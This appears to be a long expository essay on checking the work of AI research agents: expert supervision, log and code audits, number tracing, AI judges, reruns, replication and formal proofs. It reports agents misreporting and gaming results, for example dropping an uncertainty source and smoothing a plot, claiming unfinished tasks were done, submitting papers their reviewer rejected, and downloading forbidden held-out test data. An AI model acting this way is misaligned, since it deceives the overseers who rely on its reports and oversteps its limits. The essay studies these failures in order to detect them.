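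In *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation about the debris from particle collisions and checking its work throughout. He gave it only text instructions and never edited a file. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve, so he was unusually well placed to find mistakes.

Some of the errors took little expertise to spot. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Other errors were hidden in work that looked finished. Schwartz asked for a plot with a standard uncertainty band, and the result looked excellent, but he then found that Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large and had adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

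The most serious error was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice the error at first, and then needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

Schwartz also told Claude which standard cross-checks to run, such as checking whether the result reduced to a known one in a simpler case. Each took Claude about five minutes and revealed errors in the equations or code. He also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations, and they caught some of Claude's mistakes. In a few places all three models missed the same terms, and Schwartz found them himself.

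Getting the results right took about a week of the two-week project. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, so he still saved a lot of time despite the checking. The estimate comes from one expert working on a problem that suited him. A supervisor who could not have done the calculation would probably have accepted the wrong formula.

### Trust in work that looks finished

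By the third day, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz thought it looked professional until he read it closely. A student who made this many mistakes would probably have taken much longer to complete a draft, and might have shown some doubt along the way. An agent's speed and polish give a supervisor little evidence of how carefully it worked.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rely too much on automation that appears competent and may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Most of that research is about other kinds of automation, so it can't show how often scientists accept faulty papers because they read well. Jayaram and colleagues warn that AI tools could make the problem worse by removing a paper's obvious errors, leaving reviewers with fewer signs that the rest needs attention.

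An AI reviewer can also reduce the number of errors found if people trust it too much. Suppose a careful reader finds 40% of design errors and an AI reviewer finds 10%. If their misses are independent, together they find 46%. But if the person skims the paper after seeing a clean AI report and finds only 10%, together they find 19%, less than half of what the person would have found alone. It is safer for the person to read the design before seeing the AI report, or for the report to list what the AI reviewer did not check.

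### When people should check

A person can review the plan before the agent starts, interim reports while it works, or the paper at the end. Reviewing the plan can catch a missing control, but it can't show whether the agent follows the plan. An interim report can show that the agent has changed direction, and some contradictions appear only in the full paper.

More frequent checks limit the wasted work but take more of the expert's time. Suppose an agent works for N days, an expert spends h hours on a check every k days, and there is a probability p that the agent goes wrong once, at a random time. Each day of work after the error costs w hours to redo. If every check catches the error, it goes unnoticed for k/2 days on average, and the expected cost is

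(N/k) × h + p × w × (k/2).

In a 20-day project with a 50% chance of error, where each check takes one hour and an undetected error wastes four hours a day, a single check at the end leads to an average of 21 hours spent on checking and wasted work. Checking every day also leads to 21 hours, because the checks themselves take 20. Checking every four or five days reduces the total to 9. If each check catches the error only half of the time, the average delay before the error is found roughly triples, and the best interval between checks falls to two or three days.

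Evenly spaced checks are rarely ideal, because real projects don't go wrong at random times. One of the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other had considered and rejected six approaches by hour 14, with more than 100 hours left. An expert who read a short report at that point could have questioned the weak tests behind those rejections, though nobody tried this. The organisers later gave both agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers more readable, but by then both had settled on their main approach.

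Schwartz checked early and often but found the wrong formula only after Claude had revised the full draft. He had reviewed summaries of finished tasks, and the formula looked natural. It would have been more useful to require Claude to derive the formula step by step before using it, since so much of the later work depended on it.

Finding a problem at a checkpoint is useful only if the agent must deal with it. In the two unpublished-paper projects, the agents' AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their work, but they submitted their papers anyway. A supervisor can prevent this by deciding in advance which objections must stop the work, and by letting the agent continue only after a person has accepted its response to them.

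## Audits of logs, code and the source of each number

An audit compares a paper with the record of the work behind it. For a research agent, that record usually consists of the trace log, the code and the saved results. The record can settle questions about the leaf project that the paper leaves open.

The failed runs in the log show how many versions of easy-to-hard training the agent tried before it reported one. The order of the log entries shows whether it chose its metric before or after it saw the scores. The log and code show how many of the photographs the program loaded and how it split them. The dates show which version of the code produced the scores in the paper, which matters if the agent fixed a bug after saving those scores.

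### One auditor, with and without the record

Luo and colleagues measured how much this information helps. They used projects by the two research agents whose choices they had studied, and looked for four flaws: unsuitable datasets, data leakage, misuse of metrics and post-hoc selection. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They planted flaws that were rare or absent in the agents' own work. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data, then edited the log to match.

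The auditor, a version of Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to determine whether a project had one particular flaw. It received the task description, a list of signs of that flaw, and either the paper alone or the paper with the log and code. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the log and code.

Luo and colleagues also report F1, the score that FIRE-Bench uses. Here precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the auditor's detection rate:

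F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With the full record, the auditor flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. Half of the projects were flawed, so its precision was 78.3 / (78.3 + 30.0), or 72%, and its F1 was 0.75. With the paper alone, its F1 was 0.48. These scores are easy to misread, because an auditor that flagged every project would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing flawed projects from sound ones.

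| Flaw | Flaws found, paper alone | Flaws found, with log and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

The record helped most with data leakage, where F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.81, probably because the code shows directly which data the program used for training. It helped least with the choice of datasets, where the auditor still raised false alarms on 42% of the sound projects. This may be because a log can show which datasets an agent chose but not whether they suited the question.

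The auditor missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection even with the full record. The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, a different flaw, and this mistake may have contributed to the misses.

If only 10% of projects had a given flaw, about 22% of the auditor's flags would be correct when the auditor had the full record. With only the paper, about 11% would be correct, which is hardly better than picking projects at random.

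The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the flaws were planted. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and log to create leakage, but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, nobody could have found the flaw by reading it, and the comparison for leakage was bound to favour the full record. As with other seeded errors, the flaws may also have been unusually easy to find, and in practice an auditor doesn't know which flaw to look for. The experiment compared only two conditions, so its results don't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

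### Evidence that is hard to find

Access to the agent's record made a much larger difference in a newer test. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a report by their own research agent and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it had the agent's record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

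The task was easier than Luo and colleagues' test in one respect. Only the report was wrong, so the auditor could catch the error by finding the true value in the record and comparing the two. In Luo and colleagues' leakage projects, the work itself was faulty, and the auditor had to recognise the fault without a correct version to compare it with.

Finding the right entry can still be difficult. Queen and colleagues also audited the records of two other agents, with less success. One altered report gave the coverage of a dataset as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset's summary pointed to. In another case, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

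The same team tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in a paper the agent had written. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the full record and an AI auditor that could search it. In the second group, 14 of 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the first. The team summarises this as 14 times more valid errors, but with so few reviewers, one more match in the first group would have halved the ratio. The second group had both the record and the AI auditor, so the test can't separate their effects.

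A good record can also reduce how much work has to be repeated once someone finds an error. During a project on protein mutations, an audit showed that the agent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round when it did. The system had saved its state after every round, so the researchers went back to the end of the fifth, tightened the restrictions and repeated only the later work.

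People can audit records without an AI auditor, though it takes them longer. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 55 volunteers with access to the code, logs and raw outputs reviewed 140 papers by a fully automated research system. They recorded integrity violations in 47 of 282 reviews, affecting 39 papers. In 20 reviews the violation involved a made-up method or baseline, and in 16 it involved results that seemed fabricated or that the reviewer could not verify.

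Tang and colleagues show that volunteers with access to the files can find serious problems in a substantial share of papers. They also conclude that such an audit reliably catches errors that a reader of the text would miss. Their study doesn't establish this, because nobody reviewed the papers without the files and nobody counted the errors the reviewers overlooked. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the study.

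### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a number in a paper lacks support, people may suspect that the agent invented it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this is usually the wrong explanation, at least for the papers in *Into the Unknown*. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's files:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files give this value for the result that the paper describes | 158 |
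| The value exists, but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| The value does not appear in the files as a result | 6 |
| The number is a setting or an extraction mistake, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. The sample overrepresented values that the researchers' tracing program had confirmed. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

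One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. Another presented a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as the error of its method. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, a value that appears in the files only as a running time in seconds. An agent may have calculated the six numbers without a source while writing and never saved them, so they are not necessarily invented either.

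The labels are fairly dependable. Two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, though both belonged to the research team. When one annotator relabelled 20 numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards misattribution, so the first labels may have been slightly lenient towards the agents.

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. This check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files. A large project also produces so many values that a wrong number often matches one by chance. When the researchers deliberately changed the numbers, 88% of the changed values still matched a value in the files.

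### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program checks whether a matching value also belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

1. The program extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, together with its context. For a number in a sentence, the context is the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it is the row label, column heading and caption.
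2. It searches the result files and logs for values that round to the number in the paper. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores how many words the number's context shares with each matching entry, including the entry's label and file name. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words in the two contexts together and B is the number in the paper's context. If the paper's context has six words, the entry has five and they share three, then A is 8 and the score is 3 / √(8 × 6), or 0.43.
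4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values in the same context. For 0.8749, these include 0.8747 and 0.8751. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys. Otherwise it reports that it found the value but could not identify the source, or that it found no usable match.

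In one paper, an agent wrote that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found two matching entries. The better one, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a method for processing sensor data. This value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program did not certify it. The annotators agreed with the program on both numbers.

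The program certified 85 of the labelled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of these (92%) to the right source. The researchers fixed the certification rules before labelling any numbers, so they could not have tuned them to the labels.

### Numbers that the program cannot confirm

This precision reduces coverage. The program certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper and misses about two thirds of those that a person can trace, so a result labeled "not verified" may still be correct.

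These misses had mostly harmless causes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had failed to certify. For 13 of them, the program had found the correct entry but its score fell just short, often because one sentence reported several results and used many words unrelated to the entry. For 18, another entry, such as a line in a log, scored higher. For the remaining six, the files contained so many similar results that the decoys matched equally well.

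A language model is better at recognising the right source when it is worded differently, but it also accepts more mistakes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the paper's context and the three best-matching entries for each number. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the researchers had not used to adjust them.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, out of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, out of 35 |
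|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Tracing program | 51 | 6 |
| AI verifier | 91 | 11 |
| Program and AI verifier agree | 51 | 1 |

Across all the labelled results, the AI verifier accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the program accepted 7. The two work best together, because a number that both accept needs little further checking, and the AI verifier can help sort the rest before a person looks at them.

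Agents could also make their numbers easier to trace from the start. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents give results descriptive labels and insert values into the paper directly from the result files, which would prevent most copying mistakes. For systems that link each claim to its source as they write, the audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) measures the share of numbers in the paper that have a matching entry in the experiment log. Such links help but are not enough. Tang and colleagues' system linked claims to evidence and checked numbers against the source files, but the volunteers still found results they could not verify.

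### How much depends on the judge

The best-known integrity figure for research agents is that 114 of 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* failed, according to a single AI judge, GPT-6 Astra. The judge graded each paper four times, and all four grades agreed on 90% of the criteria. This agreement doesn't show that the grades were accurate, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient can be just as consistent.

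Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade 30 of the papers again, with the same criteria and instructions but different software. The first judge had passed 6 of these papers, and the second passed 12. The two judges reached the same verdict on 22.

The second judge passed twice as many papers as the first, although on average it failed only 5.4 percentage points fewer of the integrity criteria per paper. One failed criterion fails the whole paper, so a few lenient answers can change the verdict.

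If the second judge had treated the other 105 papers the same way, about 51 of the 135 would have passed, and the failure rate would have been about 62% instead of 84%. This is a rough estimate because the 30 papers were not a simple random sample. Nobody examined the disagreements to find out which judge was right, so neither rate is clearly more accurate.

Comparisons between groups of agents look more robust. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then agents with publicly available weights. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

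A judge may also check only a few numbers in each paper. The first judge gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high integrity scores, but the tracing program certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol's papers. This may be because Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly but the rest less reliably. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

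Human judgements also depend on the standard applied. Tang and colleagues' reviewers recorded a formal violation in 17% of their reviews, but 44% of the reviews described at least one problem from the study's list of integrity failures. A report could give either figure as the integrity failure rate for the same set of papers.

### What a record cannot settle

An auditor can examine only what somebody saved, and very large records are hard to examine. The tracing program could not process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large or took too long to search. A long project can produce millions of lines of logs and code, which are hard for people to search too. When time is short, it makes sense to trace the numbers that the main conclusion depends on, but the result for Opus 5.5 suggests that the other numbers may not be as reliable.

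Logs can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match their altered code, and an agent that can write to its own log could change or overwrite entries by accident. The log, like the plan, is safer stored where the agent cannot edit it.

Auditors raise false alarms too, although some of these are useful. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined an AI auditor's flags on scientific code counted as correct. Of the 20 flags the researchers read, some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, and others to contradictions in the benchmark's instructions. An agent that corrects its report after every flag may introduce new errors, so a checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) requires the agent to verify each reported problem before changing anything.

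Even a complete and accurate record may document a bad experiment. In one of Queen and colleagues' projects, the agent tried to identify paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene, by grouping genes by the first letters of their names. It therefore treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as relatives. This error undermined the conclusion of that round, although every number could have matched the files. An auditor could see the method in the record, but needed some knowledge of biology to recognize that it was wrong.

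### Whether authors have to supply the record

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper produced by an automated research system. When they wrote this in 2025, reviewers mostly judged the paper alone and occasionally looked at its code too.

Some machine learning conferences tried more thorough audits in 2026. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI agent that examined papers for the MLSys conference. Authors fixed or explained the problems it found, and the agent checked their responses. Some authors supplied training logs, so the agent could review the training without repeating it. Individual conferences ran these audits, which are not evidence that any journal, conference or funder had made full logs compulsory by late 2026.

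Letting authors respond means they can quickly correct an auditor's misunderstanding, but it also gives them some influence over the audit. In the same paper's experiments, authors' answers to a checklist could change which code an agent inspected or ran, so an auditor should choose at least some of the files independently.

Authors whose agents already keep logs could easily meet a requirement to submit everything, but reviewers would still have to find the relevant entries. It would help reviewers more if authors also had to submit a dated plan and a list of abandoned attempts, as in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, and the source file for each number in the abstract. A reviewer could then check the main result of the leaf paper in minutes and would know how many other versions the agent had tried.

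## Rerunning, replication and tests with known answers

Some errors leave no sign in the record and can be found only by running something new, such as a second training run or an entire laboratory experiment, and comparing the result with the claim. The table lists the main options roughly in order of cost, with examples from the leaf project.

| Check | Error it can find | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
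| Test with a known answer | The same photograph is in both the training and test sets | The program reads leaf lengths in the wrong unit |
| Sealed test set | The agent tuned its method to the old test photographs | The same expert mislabelled both the old and the new photographs |
| Rerunning the code | The published code does not produce the published score | The code contains a bug |
| Independent reimplementation | The original code contains a bug | The photographs themselves are unsuitable |
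| New experiment | The original photographs misled every analysis | Both experiments rest on the same false assumption |

### Tests with known answers

A researcher can test the pipeline on a problem with a known answer. Suppose half of the leaf photographs show disease. The researcher shuffles the labels so that they are unrelated to the photographs, then reruns the whole pipeline, including the split, the training and the scoring. The classifier should now be right about half the time, no better than guessing.

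With n test photographs, the standard deviation of a score produced by chance is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 1,000 photographs this is 1.58 percentage points, so 95% of such scores should fall within 1.96 × 1.58 = 3.1 points of 50%. A score of 58% is about five standard deviations away. Chance alone would produce a score that far from 50% less than once in a million runs, so the pipeline almost certainly has a fault.

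One possible fault is a split that puts some photographs in both the training and test sets. The classifier can memorise their shuffled labels and repeat them in the test. If this affects 16% of the test photographs, the expected score is 0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 50% = 58%.

The leaf collection contains several photographs of each leaf, so a random split puts many leaves in both the training and test sets. If the researcher shuffles the labels photograph by photograph, two pictures of one leaf will often get different labels. Recognising the leaf then no longer helps, and the score falls to about 50% despite the faulty split. To find this fault, the researcher has to give all photographs of a leaf the same new label. The margin for chance is then wider, and can grow from 3.1 points to 6.2 if the 1,000 test photographs show only 250 leaves.

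The test also misses information about the labels that entered the data before the shuffle. Suppose the agent used the true labels to calculate a "disease score" for each photograph and gave that score to the classifier. After the shuffle, the score no longer matches the labels, so accuracy drops to 50% and the pipeline passes. With the real labels, the classifier can get the answer from the score. Shuffling before the agent calculates anything would expose the problem. Neither version of the test detects a wrong unit, because leaf length is unrelated to the shuffled labels whether it is recorded in centimetres or inches.

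Shuffling labels is a negative control, a test in which the effect should be absent. Another is to keep the true labels but cut the leaf out of every photograph. If the classifier is still right 80% of the time, it has learned to tell the greenhouse from the field, a fault that shuffling the labels can't reveal.

A positive control is a test in which the effect should be present. In a plant trial, this could be a treatment known to work, and a weak result would point to a fault such as the worn pump. In data analysis, the researcher can insert an effect of known size. For the study of food-delivery workers, the researcher could simulate data in which heat raises orders by exactly 18%. A program that multiplied the logarithmic estimate by 100 instead of converting it to a percentage change would report 16.6%.

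A mistake in the confidence interval takes more simulations to find. If the program works, its 95% interval should contain the planted 18% in about 95% of simulated datasets. If the program converts the estimate but only multiplies the interval's limits by 100, the interval will contain 18% less often. With as much uncertainty as in the real study, it would do so in about 91% of datasets. A thousand simulated datasets would show this drop clearly, although the interval would look normal in any one of them. Simulations can't show whether the method suits the real data.

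There are too few cases from research agents to estimate a detection rate. In Fujimura's wetland study, the shuffled embeddings worked as a negative control, but the agent's first draft claimed a gain anyway. Luo and colleagues found suspicious scores in four runs of The AI Scientist by reversing the labels, though the cause turned out to be substituted data, not the leakage they were testing for. A failed control is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

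### Sealed data and timestamped plans

A sealed test set contains data that the agent cannot open while it develops its method. A person or a separate program holds the data and scores the finished method once, so the agent can't tune its method to the test or choose among methods after seeing their test scores. Telling the agent not to look protects the data much less. In Queen and colleagues' protein project, the agent downloaded held-out data despite being told not to.

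Hiding the answers is harder when agents can search the web, because the answers may be online. *SciConBench* has over 9,000 questions, each with a conclusion written by experts, and agents must use web tools to reach their own. Its software blocks access to the experts' answers, and its developers add new questions every month. The best agent in the first evaluation had an F1 of only 0.337 for factual accuracy.

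A sealed test becomes less reliable each time the agent sees a score, because the agent can try several versions and report the one that scored best by luck. Whoever holds the test can prevent this by allowing only one submission or by using fresh data each time. Fresh data help less if they have the same fault as the original data, for example if all the diseased leaves again come from a greenhouse.

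A timestamped plan records the hypothesis, the metric, the comparisons and the number of runs before the results exist. A reader can compare it with the paper and see whether the agent dropped a baseline or changed the metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a plan from each agent could have settled suspicions like David Africa's about choices made after seeing the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent spent less than half of its budget. Each could have explored freely, written a plan for one decisive experiment and still had money to run it on fresh data.

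An agent can faithfully follow a bad plan, and a plan as vague as "evaluate performance" rules out almost nothing. An agent could also run the experiment first and write the plan afterwards. Whoever holds the sealed data can prevent this by releasing it only after receiving the plan.

### Rerunning published code

Rerunning uses the same code on the same data, while replication tests the claim with new code or new data. A rerun can show that files are missing, that no script produces a number in the paper, or that a result depends on a lucky random start. But it repeats any mistake in the code, such as the swapped columns in Chang's program or an unconverted interval in the food-delivery analysis. Liu and colleagues required the original code to reproduce each figure twice, which shows that SCIRIGOR's reference results are repeatable, but not that the original analyses were right.

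Agents are now good at rerunning code that works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* examines CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can rerun published scientific code. The best agents now score close to the maximum. The paper warns that agents can take shortcuts, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent reproduced the result as intended.

AI agents also check each other's work well when rerunning it takes little compute. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies, mostly on language models small enough for others to rerun the results. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, often within hours of announcing them. The number of corrections does not show how many errors remained.

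Conference papers are a harder test. In July 2026, SAI Labs, a company that uses AI agents to review research, examined all 168 papers chosen from 23,918 submissions for oral presentation at ICML. The agents identified each paper's main claims, downloaded the available code, models and data, ran experiments where they could and compared the results with the paper. Only 104 of the papers had public code, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

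*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims, and that the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only eight. 机器之心 gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 105 completed reproductions, so the share above 80% is 9% or 8%, depending on the account. 程 describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong because the agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each. 程 rightly adds that a failed reproduction is not proof of fraud.

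Some of the faults were clearly in the papers. Code lacked files or needed software that no longer worked, and four papers depended on models that their providers had withdrawn. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but the figure in the released model was 6.31%. Another paper had a table of scores from an AI judge that was missing from its code. Nobody could have found these two faults from the paper alone, and reading the code as well doesn't guarantee finding such faults. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that the best system in a test on 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code found 46.7% of them.

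### How many failures are the agents' own

SAI's agents reproduced a median of 28% to 30% of a paper's claims, or 42% to 50% when experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware are excluded. For example, if an agent reproduces three of a paper's ten claims, fails to reproduce four and never properly tests the other three, its rate is 30% of all the claims but 43% of those it properly tested.

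Some claims went untested because of cost. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that a full rerun would cost a median of $8,900 per paper at public cloud prices, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers. The higher median may still understate the papers' reliability, because it includes claims that the agents tested badly. A company that sells research reviews has an interest in finding problems, although that does not make its results wrong.

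In a larger project at the same conference, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced.

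Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. When two teams test the same claim under the same conditions and disagree, at least one has made an error or had an unlucky run. But many of these teams probably worked under different conditions, since they had to simplify their tests to fit small budgets. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit, compared with SAI's $8,900. One participant, Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested claims on only five mathematics problems, but called the verdict "toy-scale" and marked claims that needed larger experiments as inconclusive.

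Failing a small test is only weak evidence against a claim. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and any test confirms 5% of false claims by accident. Failing a full-scale test that confirms 80% of true claims lowers that chance to 17%, while failing a small test that confirms only 30% of true claims lowers it to 42%.

People often fail to reproduce AI papers too. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI studies but excluded eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They fully reproduced six of the other 22 and partly reproduced five, with more success when code and data were available. The agents are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for SAI's low figures. To find out how much of the failure is due to the agents, someone would have to give agents and human experts the same claims and budget.

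### Writing the code again

In an independent reimplementation, someone writes new code from the paper's description and runs it on the original data. This can expose a bug in the first program, because a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake. The check is weaker if the same AI model wrote both programs, or if both use the same faulty library.

The new programmer also must not know the expected answer, because they might be tempted to adjust the code until its output matches. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this for social-science studies. One part of the system extracts a description of the methods from the paper. The agents that write the code receive this description and the data, but not the paper, its code or its results. A program then compares the new tables with the published ones cell by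 cell.

Even a careful reimplementation can fail to reproduce a correct result. The Russian-language report *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes a test of agents on 14 astronomy papers. For one paper, the researchers specified 12 analyses in advance, which differed in how they selected objects, masked parts of the sky and corrected the parallax, the apparent shift in position from which astronomers calculate distance. The analyses gave lengths from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

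The paper included the necessary parallax correction, but the agents did not recognise its importance until they saw how it changed the result. An outsider who had tried one of the other 11 analyses might have concluded that the paper was wrong. Fixing the list in advance also guarded against selective reporting, because the researchers ran all 12 analyses before they found the match. An agent that stopped at the first match could have reported a successful reproduction without mentioning the other analyses.

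Papers often leave such choices open. Thirteen of the 14 papers had appeared in *Nature*, and the researchers found ambiguities in the methods or their interpretation in 11 of these. An agent that matches a paper's number may therefore have reached it by luck or by another acceptable route, rather than by following the original reasoning.

Agents can do better when they have to keep evidence for each claim. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent turned the claims in a paper into a list of targets and could finish only when its files contained evidence for them. Over 12 runs on four papers, it matched all 158 targets. The agent wrote the list itself, much as the agent in the kernel study checked its experiments against its own launcher, so this was a less strict test than a list written by someone else would have been. Repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets,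 and their numbers differed in how closely they matched the original.

Someone also has to decide whether a replication succeeded. *PaperBench*, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, found that an expert can need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Its best AI judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against expert grades, which is accurate enough to compare agents but risky to rely on when judging a single disputed paper.

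Pielke argues in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that AI has made independent checks of published research far cheaper. One case he describes shows why the checker's work needs to be open too. Anonymous auditors used AI to examine 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and reported 147 serious problems. They classified 94 of these as contested choices, which are not necessarily errors, and found nothing that overturned a paper's core result. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". The auditors published their findings without the underlying code or data, so outsiders can't repeat the audit to see who is right.

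### New experiments

A new experiment can expose faults in the original data, such as contaminated cells or a worn pump, that reanalysing the old data would not remove. It is usually the most expensive check, especially in a physical laboratory, and the most convincing when people who expect a different result carry it out. In 1953, the geochemist Clair Patterson used a new technique to show that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old, 1.2 billion years older than earlier estimates. Able critics tried hard to prove him wrong but failed (Zimmer, 2026).

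Some experiments test a claim much better than others. The robot scientist Adam, which King describes as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself, worked with several competing hypotheses about yeast genes. It chose experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis was true, carried them out and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Repeating an experiment won't help decide between two hypotheses that predict the same result. A new experiment in a second laboratory can also repeat the first one's mistake, for instance if both laboratories buy cells from the same mislabelled batch.

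Scientists often get little credit for finding errors in other people's results. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) compares two papers about AI predictions of what enzymes do. The first appeared in *Nature Communications* and had 22,000 views. The second, a preprint, reported serious errors in the first, including hundreds of incorrect predictions, and received a fraction of the attention. Even if replication becomes easier, scientists may not do much more of it while the rewards are so uneven.

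### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean, a program for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language, can catch nearly every invalid step in a mathematical proof. Its core checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the basic axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if a step doesn't. Ordinary written proofs have no such check. When OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a set of attempts at ten research problems, it acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

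Lean suits AI systems because its check of a proof doesn't depend on how reliable the author is. Language models can reason well but still make mistakes, so Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues use Lean on open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The start-up Axiom pairs its AI's Lean proofs with versions that people can read, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of them, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A theorem may still be true if Lean rejects its proof, because the argument may be right but lack a step that Lean needs.

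On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model generated the arguments, and each result comes with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a step without a proof. OpenAI staff helped write the manuscripts and translate the arguments into Lean, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

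The corrections since then have concerned credit and history. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One expert, the mathematician Stephen Miller, argues that OpenAI effectively plagiarised his research. OpenAI had also stated that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, and it later changed the wording. Lean could not have found either fault, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

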